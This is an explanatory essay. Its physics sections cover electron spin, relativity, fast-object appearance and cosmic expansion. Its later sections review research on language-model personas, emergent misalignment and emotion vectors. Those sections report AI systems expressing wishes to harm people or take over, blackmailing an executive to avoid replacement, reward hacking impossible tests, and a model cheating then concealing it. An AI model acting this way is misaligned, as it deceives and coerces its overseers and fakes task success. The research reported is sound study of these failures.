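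The calculation above uses Newton's formula for angular momentum, which is unreliable near the speed of light. *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"* points out that stresses in the ball's surface also matter in relativity, and that nobody had yet found the exact solution that would show whether every classical model fails. The figure of 170 is therefore a sign that the picture is being used outside the conditions it came from, more than a proof that no rotating electron is possible.

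A second problem was that the spinning electron's magnetism came out too weak. The magnetic strength of an ordinary rotating charge is in fixed proportion to its angular momentum, and *Uma breve história do spin* (2025), a history of spin in Portuguese, notes that this rule would give the electron only half the magnetism that Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit needed. They knew this but were not very worried, because the rule assumes that mass and charge are spread in the same way. If the mass fills the ball and the charge sits on its surface, the magnetism rises by two-thirds, which is most of the increase they needed.

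They were more worried about the speed. When Hendrik Lorentz raised the problem, Uhlenbeck asked their supervisor, Paul Ehrenfest, not to publish the paper, but Ehrenfest had already sent it off. Kronig had worked out much of the same idea some months earlier but dropped it after Pauli criticised it. Kronig's decision was more cautious, but it lost him the discovery. The impossible speed was a good reason to stop picturing the electron as a ball with a surface, but the explanation of the spectra needed only a certain amount of angular momentum, a magnet of a certain strength, and two possible directions.

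| Feature of a spinning, charged ball | Does the electron have it? | Standing now |
|---|---|---|
| Angular momentum | Yes, ħ/2 along any direction one measures | Positive analogy |
| Acts as a magnet | Yes | Positive analogy |
| Ordinary ratio of magnetism to angular momentum | No, about twice as much | Negative analogy |
| Can spin faster or slower | No, the amount never changes | Negative analogy |
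| Can have its axis measured at any angle to a field | No, a measurement gives one of two results | Negative analogy |
| Is back where it started after one full turn | No, its quantum description needs two turns | Negative analogy |
| Has parts that move round an axis | Disputed | Neutral analogy |

The angular momentum in the top row is real. Reversing the magnetism of a hanging iron rod makes the rod turn slightly, because most of its magnetism comes from electron spin and the total angular momentum has to stay the same.

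*How Electrons Spin* argues that most textbooks would go too far in putting the bottom row in the negative analogy and telling students that nothing is literally rotating. In Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, the electron can be treated as a field whose mass and charge are spread over a region and flow round an axis. The region is large enough that nothing has to move faster than light. On this reading, the magnetism is twice the ordinary amount because the charge goes round twice as fast as the mass, which would be impossible in a solid ball.

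## Checking the picture near the speed of light and across the universe

Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit worried about their spinning electron because its surface would have had to move faster than light. About thirty years earlier, the 16-year-old Albert Einstein had imagined catching up with a beam of light. Light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields, so someone travelling alongside it should see a wave that stays still, as a surfer does. Einstein thought no such wave existed. He recalled late in life that this paradox already contained the germ of special relativity.

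### What chasing light could prove

Einstein's picture of chasing a light beam did not by itself dispose of the ether, though people often retell the story as if it had. Norton's *Chasing a Beam of Light* shows how a supporter of the ether could have answered each of Einstein's three reasons for rejecting a frozen light wave. Einstein said that nobody has experienced one, but nobody has moved through the ether at the speed of light either. He said that Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism rule it out, but a short calculation shows that they allow it for an observer moving through the ether at that speed. He also felt that the laws of nature should be the same for the chaser as for someone standing on the earth, because the chaser could not know that he was moving. An ether theorist would reply that the chaser could know from seeing the light frozen.

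Norton concedes that the thought may have been just a clever boy's hunch, since Einstein did not study Maxwell's theory until two years later. But he thinks it became a much stronger argument when Einstein used it against a different theory. Some time before 1905, Einstein tried out an "emission" theory, in which light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to the source, like a ball thrown from a moving cart. Such a theory needs no ether. However, a lamp moving away at the speed of light would leave behind a frozen wave that people could encounter while standing still.

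All three of Einstein's reasons are now somewhat convincing. If fast-moving sources produce frozen light, it is odd that nobody has found any. An emission theory could also hardly depart from the laws of unchanging electric and magnetic fields, which physicists had tested for half a century and which rule out a frozen wave. Lastly, a wave's colour, brightness and polarisation at one instant would not show whether it was about to move. Physicists use equations like Maxwell's to calculate the next moment from the present one, so nobody could write equations of that kind for an emission theory.

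Norton bases this account partly on remarks in a 1912 letter and a 1950s interview, and presents it as plausible rather than established. If he is right, the same picture was a poor argument against the ether but a good one against emission theories, and Einstein needed to know the physics to tell the difference. The picture also did not give him a replacement theory. Norton writes elsewhere that Einstein spent years trying to modify the theory of electricity and magnetism, and thought of modifying space and time only in the final weeks. He suggests that this idea may have come from measurements of light in moving water and of the apparent positions of stars, rather than from imagining clocks.

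### Why "now" seems the same for everyone

Einstein wrote that nobody could resolve the paradox while a belief in absolute simultaneity remained "rooted unrecognized in the unconscious". This is the belief that if two distant events happen at the same time for one person, they happen at the same time for everybody. Most people assume this without realizing that it is an assumption.

Special relativity starts from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at constant velocity, and all of these observers measure the same speed for light in empty space, however its source is moving. Suppose a train passes a platform at 0.6 times the speed of light. Its passengers measure it as 300 metres long, and a lamp flashes at its midpoint. For them, the light travels 150 metres in each direction, so it reaches both ends after half a microsecond.

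People on the platform also find that the light travels at its usual speed in both directions. But for them, the rear of the train is moving toward the light and the front is moving away from it. They measure the train as only 240 metres long, so each end is 120 metres from the flash. The gap between the light and the rear closes at 1.6 times the speed of light, so the light reaches the rear in 0.25 microseconds. The gap to the front closes at only 0.4 times the speed of light, so the light takes 1 microsecond to get there. The two arrivals are simultaneous for the passengers but 0.75 microseconds apart for the people on the platform.

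To see where the 240 metres comes from, imagine that a passenger shines a light straight up from the floor to the ceiling. Suppose this takes a time *t* by the platform's clocks. Seen from the platform, the light covers a slanting path of length *ct*, where *c* is its speed, while the train moves forward 0.6*ct*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the carriage is √(1 − 0.36) × *ct* high, or 0.8*ct*. The passengers find that the light travelled only this height, so their clocks record 0.8*t*. A second on the train's clocks therefore takes longer than a second on the platform's, by a factor of

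1 ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

where *v* is the speed of the train. The people on the platform find the train shorter by the same factor, and 300 ÷ 1.25 is 240.

At 30 metres a second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, this factor exceeds 1 by only 5 parts in 10¹⁵. A clock in the car would take about six million years to fall a second behind. At that speed, passengers on the 300-metre train and bystanders would disagree about the light's arrival by a tenth of a trillionth of a second. So daily life gives people no reason to doubt that everyone shares a single "now".

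Moving slowly does not guarantee this by itself, because the disagreement also grows with distance. At low speeds it is roughly the speed times the distance, divided by *c*². The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If one person walks towards it at a metre a second and another sits on a bench, they differ by about three days over what is happening there "now". Neither will ever notice, since light from those events will take 2.5 million years to arrive.

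### How students keep the old "now"

Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos (2001), in *Student understanding of time in special relativity*, studied what happens to this belief when people learn relativity. They questioned about 800 students at three American universities, from beginners to physics graduate students. In their main question, two volcanoes 300 kilometres apart, Mount Rainier and Mount Hood, erupt at the same time for someone on the ground. A spacecraft is flying from Rainier towards Hood, in most versions at 0.8 times the speed of light. In the spacecraft's frame of reference, as measured by clocks and rulers moving with it, Hood erupts first, by about 1.3 milliseconds at that speed.

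When students only had to draw diagrams of the events for the ground and for the spacecraft, six out of seven graduate students drew the eruptions as simultaneous in both. When the researchers asked 49 introductory students which volcano erupted first for the spacecraft, all of them correctly said that the eruptions were not simultaneous. But about a quarter wrongly put Rainier first, and another quarter chose Hood for the wrong reason, that the spacecraft, flying towards it, would meet its light sooner.

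That argument is about when the pilot sees the eruption, not when it happens. To separate the two, the researchers placed the spacecraft directly over Rainier as it erupted. The pilot then sees Rainier erupt first even though Hood erupted first, so students who confuse the two times get the wrong answer. After lessons on the subject, about 10 per cent of 73 introductory students and 25 per cent of 93 advanced undergraduates answered correctly. Three-quarters of the introductory students chose Rainier.

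The final version told students that everyone in the problem allows for the time light takes to reach them. Only 7 of 23 graduate students got it right on their doctoral qualifying exam. In interviews, four of seven students said the eruptions would turn out to be simultaneous once the pilot allowed for the light's travel time. One said "we will all figure out that the events were simultaneous".

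These students had learned that simultaneity is relative, but took this to mean that light reaches different people at different times, so they could still believe in a single "now". But the 0.75 microseconds in the train example remain after the people on the platform allow for the light's travel time to their eyes.

The word "observer" may contribute to the mistake. In relativity it means a whole system of clocks and rulers, but it brings to mind a person standing in one place and looking. In another question, a seismologist midway between the volcanoes sees both eruptions at once, while an assistant sits at the foot of Mount Rainier. Neither is moving, so they share a frame of reference and the eruptions are simultaneous for both. After instruction, only about 30 per cent of introductory students and 40 per cent of advanced undergraduates gave this answer. One graduate student thought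 the order would depend on whether the assistant was blind, because the sound from Mount Hood would take so long to arrive.

Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos later designed lessons that make students confront the contradiction. Their paper, *The challenge of changing deeply-held student beliefs about the relativity of simultaneity*, describes the result as "intense cognitive conflict", which suggests that ordinary teaching had let most students avoid it.

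### What a fast object looks like

The students mistook what a person sees for what happens, but many physicists made the opposite mistake and assumed that a person would see whatever the clocks and rulers measured. If people on the platform measured a 300-metre train as 240 metres long, these physicists expected a photograph to show it squashed to 240 metres. In George Gamow's popular stories, a bank clerk called Mr Tompkins dreams of a city where light is very slow, and a passing cyclist looks flattened in this way.

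Einstein encouraged the idea. *History of Topics in Special Relativity/Penrose–Terrell* points out that in a 1918 appendix he described the contracted length as what a "snapshot" would record. His derivation was correct, but the word was misleading. He probably knew that a photograph would show something else, because he had earlier recommended a 1914 work in which the philosopher Joseph Petzoldt explained why.

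A photograph records light that arrives at the same moment. Light from the far parts of an object has further to travel, so it left earlier, when the object was somewhere else. Suppose the train is coming straight towards the camera at 0.6 times the speed of light. Light from the rear arrives together with the light that leaves the front as it passes. The train's contracted length is 240 metres and the light gains on the front at 0.4 times its own speed, so it travels 240 ÷ 0.4 = 600 metres before it draws level. In the photograph, the train appears to stretch over 600 metres of track. When the train is going away, the same reasoning gives 240 ÷ 1.6 = 150 metres, so neither photograph shows the contracted length.

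A solid object passing sideways near the speed of light can look rotated in a photograph. If a cube one metre wide passes a distant camera at 0.8 times the speed of light, contraction shortens it to 0.6 metres along its direction of travel. All parts of the face nearest the camera are about equally far from it, so that face looks 0.6 metres wide. Light from the far edge of the trailing side has to travel an extra metre, so it left when the cube was 0.8 metres further back. The cube has since moved out of the light's way, so the trailing side, which would normally be hidden, appears as a strip 0.8 metres wide. The moving cube therefore looks like a stationary one turned through 53 degrees, which would show the same two widths.

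Roger Penrose and James Terrell worked this out independently in 1959. Penrose showed that a sphere keeps a round outline at any speed, and Terrell announced the "invisibility" of the shortening, which is usually called the Lorentz contraction. Parts of the answer were already in print. The astronomer Henry Plummer had shown in 1910 that an observer's speed changes the size of a small patch of sky in a photograph but not its shape, and in 1924 Anton Lampa published a paper on how a moving rod looks. Physicists had evidently forgotten both. Nobody could photograph a cube moving fast enough to show the effect, so the mistake had no practical consequences that might have exposed it.

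The picture of "rotation" can also be taken too far. Physics FAQ gives the example of a railway carriage, which would look somewhat turned while its wheels stayed on the track. If the object is close to the camera, its straight edges also look curved. *A Pedagogic Approach To Visualization In Special Relativity* (2018) proposes calling the effect a distortion instead, because nothing rotates and the name "rotation" has caused confusion even in the professional literature.

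*A snapshot of relativistic motion* (Hornof, Helm and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Vienna that reproduced the effect by slowing light, in a sense, to less than two metres a second. The researchers built a one-metre cube out of bars, already shortened to 60 per cent of its length in one direction, and lit it with laser pulses lasting a trillionth of a second. After each pulse, their camera opened for only 300 trillionths of a second, so it caught light from one slice of the cube. By changing the delay between pulse and exposure, they photographed 32 slices, each six centimetres further away than the last.

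They then moved the cube 4.8 centimetres, which is how far it would travel at 0.8 times the speed of light while light crossed six centimetres. They photographed all the slices again and repeated this for many positions. Then they combined the slices whose light would have reached a camera at the same time, taking the more distant slices from earlier positions. The resulting cube looked rotated, as the theory predicts. Hornof and colleagues did the same for a sphere at 0.999 times the speed of light, using a model that was almost a flat disc. In the combined picture it looked round, and its north pole, which had pointed at the camera, was at the edge. The sphere came out 11 per cent too wide because the team had to tilt the disc to light it properly.

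The experiment shows that the delay of light is enough to make a contracted object look like an uncontracted one seen from another angle. It gives no evidence that fast objects contract, because nothing in the laboratory moved near the speed of light and the team built the contraction into the models. Physicists have other grounds for believing that fast objects contract.

### An explosion seen from outside

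People who picture the big bang as an explosion usually imagine themselves floating in dark, empty space, watching matter fly outwards from a point in front of them. *Common Big Bang Misconceptions* (Cambridge University Press, 1999) notes that the name suggests an explosion, and finds such fallacies even among the most able students.

Lineweaver and Davis (2005), in *Misconceptions about the Big Bang*, explain why there is nowhere for the spectator to float. A bomb explodes at one place, and the high pressure there pushes material into the surrounding space. In the big bang model, density and pressure were the same everywhere, so no difference in pressure pushed anything outwards. The expansion has no centre and needs no empty space around it.

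They suggest imagining life as an ant on an inflating balloon. The ant's walk to its aphids takes five minutes one day, six the next and seven the day after, because the ground between them is growing even though the aphids are not walking away. This picture is still human-like, since the ant walks, keeps time and draws conclusions, but it puts the observer inside the thing that expands. It also has a negative analogy. A balloon has a centre and swells into the air around it, whereas space in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, can expand without anything outside it.

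The two pictures give different answers about speed. By Hubble's law, a galaxy's speed away from us is its distance multiplied by the Hubble constant, which is about 70 kilometres a second for every megaparsec (3.26 million light years). Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a galaxy recedes at the speed of light when it is roughly 4,300 megaparsecs, or 14 billion light years, away. Galaxies beyond this distance, called the Hubble distance, recede faster than light.

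This is consistent with the rule that nothing can move through space faster than light, because distant galaxies are more or less at rest in the space around them, as the aphids are on the rubber. No galaxy overtakes a beam of light, and anyone living in one would measure the usual speed for the light passing by. The rule seems to be broken if we picture the galaxies as debris flying through space.

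Davis and Lineweaver (2004), in *Expanding Confusion*, collected misleading statements about the expansion of the universe from textbooks and well-known physicists. Richard Feynman said in lectures of 1962–63 that it made no sense to worry about galaxies receding faster than light, since "they would never be observable by hypothesis". But astronomers do observe such galaxies, and hundreds were known by 2004. In the standard model of the universe, every galaxy with a redshift above 1.46 is receding faster than light. (At a redshift of 1.46, light reaches us with a wavelength 146 per cent longer than when it set out.)

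Light emitted toward us from beyond the Hubble distance at first gets further away, like a child running the wrong way on a moving walkway. But the Hubble constant falls over time, so the Hubble distance grows and can eventually overtake the light. The light is then in a region that recedes more slowly than light travels, so it starts to approach us. All the light now reaching us from roughly the first five billion years of the universe moved away from us at first. The oldest light we can detect, the cosmic microwave background, came from matter that was receding at about 58 times the speed of light.

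Some physicists would prefer not to mention these speeds, because nobody can measure them directly. Davis and Lineweaver reply that nobody can say the universe is expanding without some notion of distance and speed. They accept that the speeds depend on how one defines time. They use the time since the big bang, measured by imagined clocks that move with the galaxies, which in effect gives the whole universe a shared "now". With a different definition, no galaxy need exceed the speed of light, but the density of the universe would vary with distance from us. Cosmologists choose their shared "now" because it is convenient, whereas people usually assume one without noticing.

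### Getting the everyday answer back

A new theory should agree with the old one under everyday conditions, otherwise it will contradict what people have already checked. Emission theories of light, for example, had to reproduce the known behaviour of static fields.

Special relativity meets it, as its rule for adding speeds shows. If a train moves at speed *v* and a passenger walks forward at speed *u*, someone on the platform measures the passenger's speed as

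(*u* + *v*) ÷ (1 + *uv*/*c*²)

For a train moving at 30 metres a second and a passenger walking forward inside it at 1 metre a second, the relativistic formula gives a combined speed about a hundred-trillionth of a metre a second below 31, so simple addition is almost exactly right. If both speeds are 0.6 times the speed of light, the formula gives 0.88 times the speed of light, while simple addition gives 1.2. If either speed is the speed of light, the combined speed is also the speed of light.

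This also means that if Einstein had chased his beam at 0.999 times the speed of light, he would still have measured the light moving away from him at full speed. Dennis Lehmkuhl, an editor of Einstein's papers, told Discover that the main outcome of the thought experiment is "that it doesn't work".

The formula explains why ordinary addition of speeds feels certain: its error is far too small to notice when someone walks along a train. The speed at which the intuition becomes unreliable depends on how much accuracy one needs. The clock factor reaches 1.01 at about 14 per cent of the speed of light, or 42,000 kilometres a second, so anyone who can accept an error of one per cent can ignore it below that speed, while the best atomic clocks can detect it at the speed of a car.

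A wrong theory may also pass this check. For decades, astronomers converted galaxies' redshifts into speeds with a special relativity formula that treats a galaxy as an object flying through space. Davis and Lineweaver compare it with the formula for expanding space. The table gives present speeds in their standard model, as multiples of the speed of light.

| Redshift | Flying through space | Expanding space | Redshift times the speed of light |
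|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 1.46 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.46 |
| 3.78 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 3.78 |

All three methods agree for nearby galaxies, so those galaxies could not have shown which method was correct. The bottom row is for a real quasar, an extremely bright galactic centre. One student textbook gave its recession speed as 92 per cent of the speed of light.

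Exploding stars called type Ia supernovae seemed to offer a way to choose between the formulas. Those at a redshift of 1 appear to last about four weeks instead of two. In an early version of their paper on other people's confusions, the specialists Davis and Lineweaver argued that special relativity predicted the wrong duration. They had included the slowing of a moving clock but forgotten that a receding star sends each later flash from further away, so the light takes longer to arrive. With that delay added, both theories predict the same duration. Gamow's picture of the cyclist also leaves out the travel time of light.

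The brightness of the supernovae does separate the theories, because it depends on how far away they are. Special relativity cannot handle a changing expansion rate, so Davis and Lineweaver had to assume a constant one. They admit that someone could adjust the theory to fit better, though they see no justification for it. With a constant rate, special relativity's prediction was 23 standard deviations from that of the standard model, which fits the data. Multiplying the redshift by the speed of light, with no correction, gave a prediction 12 standard deviations away.

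## Using human psychology to predict language models

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to imitate human writing. That gives us a reason to expect the models to behave like people, which we lack when we compare light beams or galaxies to objects we have handled.

In the first stage, called pre-training, the program learns to predict what comes next in a vast number of books, articles, forum conversations and pieces of code. Suppose that in one story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Predicting the next line well requires the program to represent what Linda and David each know and want. In the second stage, post-training, developers give the program dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the program until the Assistant's replies are helpful and accurate.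 Someone who chats with Claude is reading lines a language model has written for this character.

Language models learn by copying human writing, which is a good reason to expect them to resemble people in some ways, but not in every way. In a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter listed some obvious differences. A language model can write a whole file of code in one pass without getting tired or bored, and it starts each session with no memory of the last one except what it can reread in its notes.

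### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a theory of what in a language model resembles a person. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they say that most of the ideas predate their paper. In their view, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do to Linda and David.

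*The persona selection model* formally treats training as evidence about what the Assistant is like. After pre-training, the language model in effect holds several hypotheses about this. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and weakens the others. One can then predict what the system will do next by asking what the Assistant would do.

The theory was partly a response to a surprising result from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

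Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would slip a security flaw into someone else's code. The table shows this reasoning for one training example, using made-up figures and only three kinds of Assistant.

| Kind of Assistant | Probability before training | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | Probability after an unasked flaw | Chance of writing it on request | Probability after a requested flaw |
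|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 90% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 90% | 1% |

A flaw that the user didn't ask for makes it far more likely that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious character would also give bad answers about other things. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would supply it, so the example doesn't help identify which one the Assistant is. In experiments, changing the prompt in this way, which developers call inoculation prompting, prevented the broad misalignment even though the code was the same. Marks and colleagues compare it with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

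The theory also fits some stranger results. A language model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said the United States had 38 states. Another, trained to respond like the good Terminator from the second film, behaved like the evil one when told the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

Researchers have also found likely traces of these characters inside the models. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern that became more active when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o developed emergent misalignment. The pattern also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better.

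### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that believers in the theory would have been just as satisfied with it if emergent misalignment had never appeared. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained rather than malicious, so believers could have argued that the Assistant should become careless but stay well-meaning. The critic asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

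This is a fair complaint. If the table assumed that a careless programmer writes such flaws 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, carelessness would become the leading hypothesis, at 75 per cent, and malice would be at only 21. One of the theory's proposers replied that malice would still be above its starting probability, which is all the theory needs. They also said that the training examples look worse than ordinary sloppiness, and estimated that about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that lets anyone read, change or run a file. The critic admitted that the bird names were harder to explain both ways.

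The reply supports the direction of the prediction but not its size. With the table's original figures, three flawed examples in a row would make malice 99 per cent likely, and real training uses many more than three. Yet broadly malicious answers are still fairly rare in these models, as stated in the same reply. Marks and colleagues themselves think it somewhat too strong to say that training simply updates a set of hypotheses.

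Mistakes that no person would make raise a similar problem. Language models that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a character in a story saying that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. The line would count against the idea that the author was trying to portray the character only if it served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. Marks and colleagues think that most strange mistakes happen when a language model tries to portray a knowledgeable Assistant and fails.

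This explanation is reasonable for counting letters, but it needs its own test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour shows only that the simulation went wrong, no behaviour can count against the theory. If the language model cannot compare 9.11 with 9.9, it should make the same mistake when writing lines for a mathematics teacher in a story. If the teacher gets it right and the Assistant gets it wrong, lack of ability does not explain the Assistant's mistake.

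Marks and colleagues make some predictions that could fail. Suppose developers want the Assistant to keep its instructions private. They could train it to say, falsely, that it doesn't know the instructions, or to say, truthfully, that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues expect training on the false answer to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. If two otherwise identical models trained on the different answers were equally honest elsewhere, that would be evidence against the theory. They also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so a dangerous model with motives unlike those of any person or fictional character would be a serious problem for their theory.

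### Tests of the persona explanation

Later experiments suggest that choosing a bad character is only part of what happens in emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four language models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4.1's answers to open questions fell from 93 to 42 on a 100-point scale of good behavior after training on insecure code, but scored 94 after training on secure code. The other three models' scores also fell most after training on insecure code.

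Costa and Vicente then had each model play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each person. The portrayals became cruder after training. This would be surprising if training had only replaced a good Assistant with a bad one, because the models should then still have been able to play everyone else. GPT-4o originally gave one of the two most extreme ratings in 19 per cent of its answers, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Answers given as the same person also became less consistent, though much of this happened after training on secure code too. GPT-4o could still follow instructions perfectly in a simple lookup task, so it had not just stopped understanding the question format.

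The theory allows for this but would not have predicted it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) likewise notes that persona selection does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested where the bad character comes from. Strengthening a single internal pattern linked to such characters made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found stories of villains and domination. Training on those human-written stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did.

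This is partly to be expected if the evidence has to be about the Assistant, because a story about a villain provides little evidence about who is answering the user's questions. However, Vetter and colleagues think the phrasing of machine-written text may also matter, and a theory about character does not explain why it would.

The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a result by Drake and Eberstadt in which training a small set of added weights on insecure code activated the bad persona, but adjusting the whole model on identical data did not. It also describes a run in which pushing the model away from that persona during training raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. If the examples served only as evidence about a character, they should have pointed to the same character regardless of the training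 method.

### Is there anyone behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the language model is like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters in it. At the other, it is what some researchers call a shoggoth, a tentacled alien that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. If the second view is right, knowing the Assistant's character thoroughly would not be enough to predict what the system will do.

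One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than the text it writes as itself. They wrote a message in which a user promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless sum about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave each outcome about half the time.

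The language model was writing the user's words here, so it was not playing the Assistant. A shoggoth with preferences would explain the result, but so would a simulator in which the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or one that has learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Marks and colleagues conclude that such observations do little to decide between the views.

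They also describe a simple way the human picture could create a blind spot. Suppose a language model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob is telling the truth, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing, even though the system as a whole is withholding information.

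There is reason to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from characters for now, because a model that can already simulate people with goals has little need for another mechanism to please users. But programs have learned superhuman chess without any human games to imitate, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Marks and colleagues accept that their theory may become less useful as developers do more post-training, although they had not seen this happen during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that persona theory is incomplete even for present systems and risky to rely on for later ones.

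### Looking for desperation inside Claude

A character in a story may act differently when desperate, so a language model that writes such stories well probably represents desperation in some way. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for this representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with representations of 170 other emotions, from "blissful" to "vindictive" (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

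As a language model reads or writes, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a pattern for each emotion as follows:

1. They had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt the emotion. The stories could not name it or use a direct synonym.
2. They recorded the activations as the model processed the stories, and averaged them for each emotion.
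3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about this one.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. To check that the vectors did more than respond to emotional words, the researchers changed only the dose in a message where a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the message sounded cheerful in both cases.

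They then steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector while it wrote. In one test, the Assistant works for a fictional company and reads in the company's emails that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up 100,000 numbers faster than Python's built-in method can. An honest programmer would report that this is impossible. But the numbers in the test are evenly spaced, so a program can pass by checking a few of them and using a shortcut that gives wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call passing a test this way reward hacking. The table gives the results for steering at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations.

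| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking in the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering against desperation to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. The blackmail tests used an early version of the model, because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

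Human psychology would suggest these directions, since desperate people do things that calm people would not. Other vectors were harder to predict. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but a lot of anger made the Assistant reveal the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. Less nervousness led to more blackmail, with fewer moral reservations. Human psychology can explain each result after the fact, but it could have explained several other outcomes equally well.

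Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns of behaviour "functional emotions", but do not claim that Claude feels anything or that they have found a lasting mood. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they work in much the same way for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. The researchers also trained a detector to find an emotion that a character was not currently expressing. It did well on their own test dialogues, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers expect blackmail and reward hacking to have many causes besides these vectors.

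### An emotion or a situation?

The stories about desperate people were also about people who had run out of options. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may track such situations rather than emotions. On this explanation, a language model represents how many options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. These features occur alongside emotional words in human writing, so a search for emotions will pick up some of them. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work because it makes the model represent the situation as having fewer options left.

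Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In some episodes, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell once the model found a way to cheat. In others, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. Peiris thinks an account based on situations covers both findings, while no single account based on emotions does. But human emotions also have mixed effects, since fear can make someone careful and desperation can make the same person reckless.

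Peiris also finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This is weaker evidence, because people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs.

The most useful part of the argument is a test of whether emotions drive the model's behaviour. In two episodes in Anthropic's report, the model broke a rule or cheated and then hid what it had done. The report describes internal patterns for concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but doesn't include measurements of the emotion vectors. If emotions drive the behaviour, the vectors should stay active during the cover-up. If the model represents its situation in other terms, they may be inactive while the concealment patterns are strong. A monitor that tracked only desperation would then miss some of the behaviour it was meant to detect. Peiris suggests that Anthropic may already have the data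 needed for the test.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional". They would not require a functional emotion to involve a body or conscious feelings. But fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they say that Anthropic's findings include no such reorganisation. They think Claude has learned the concept of fear, which influences its output as any other part of the context would. They would accept sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response a model makes as evidence of functional emotion.

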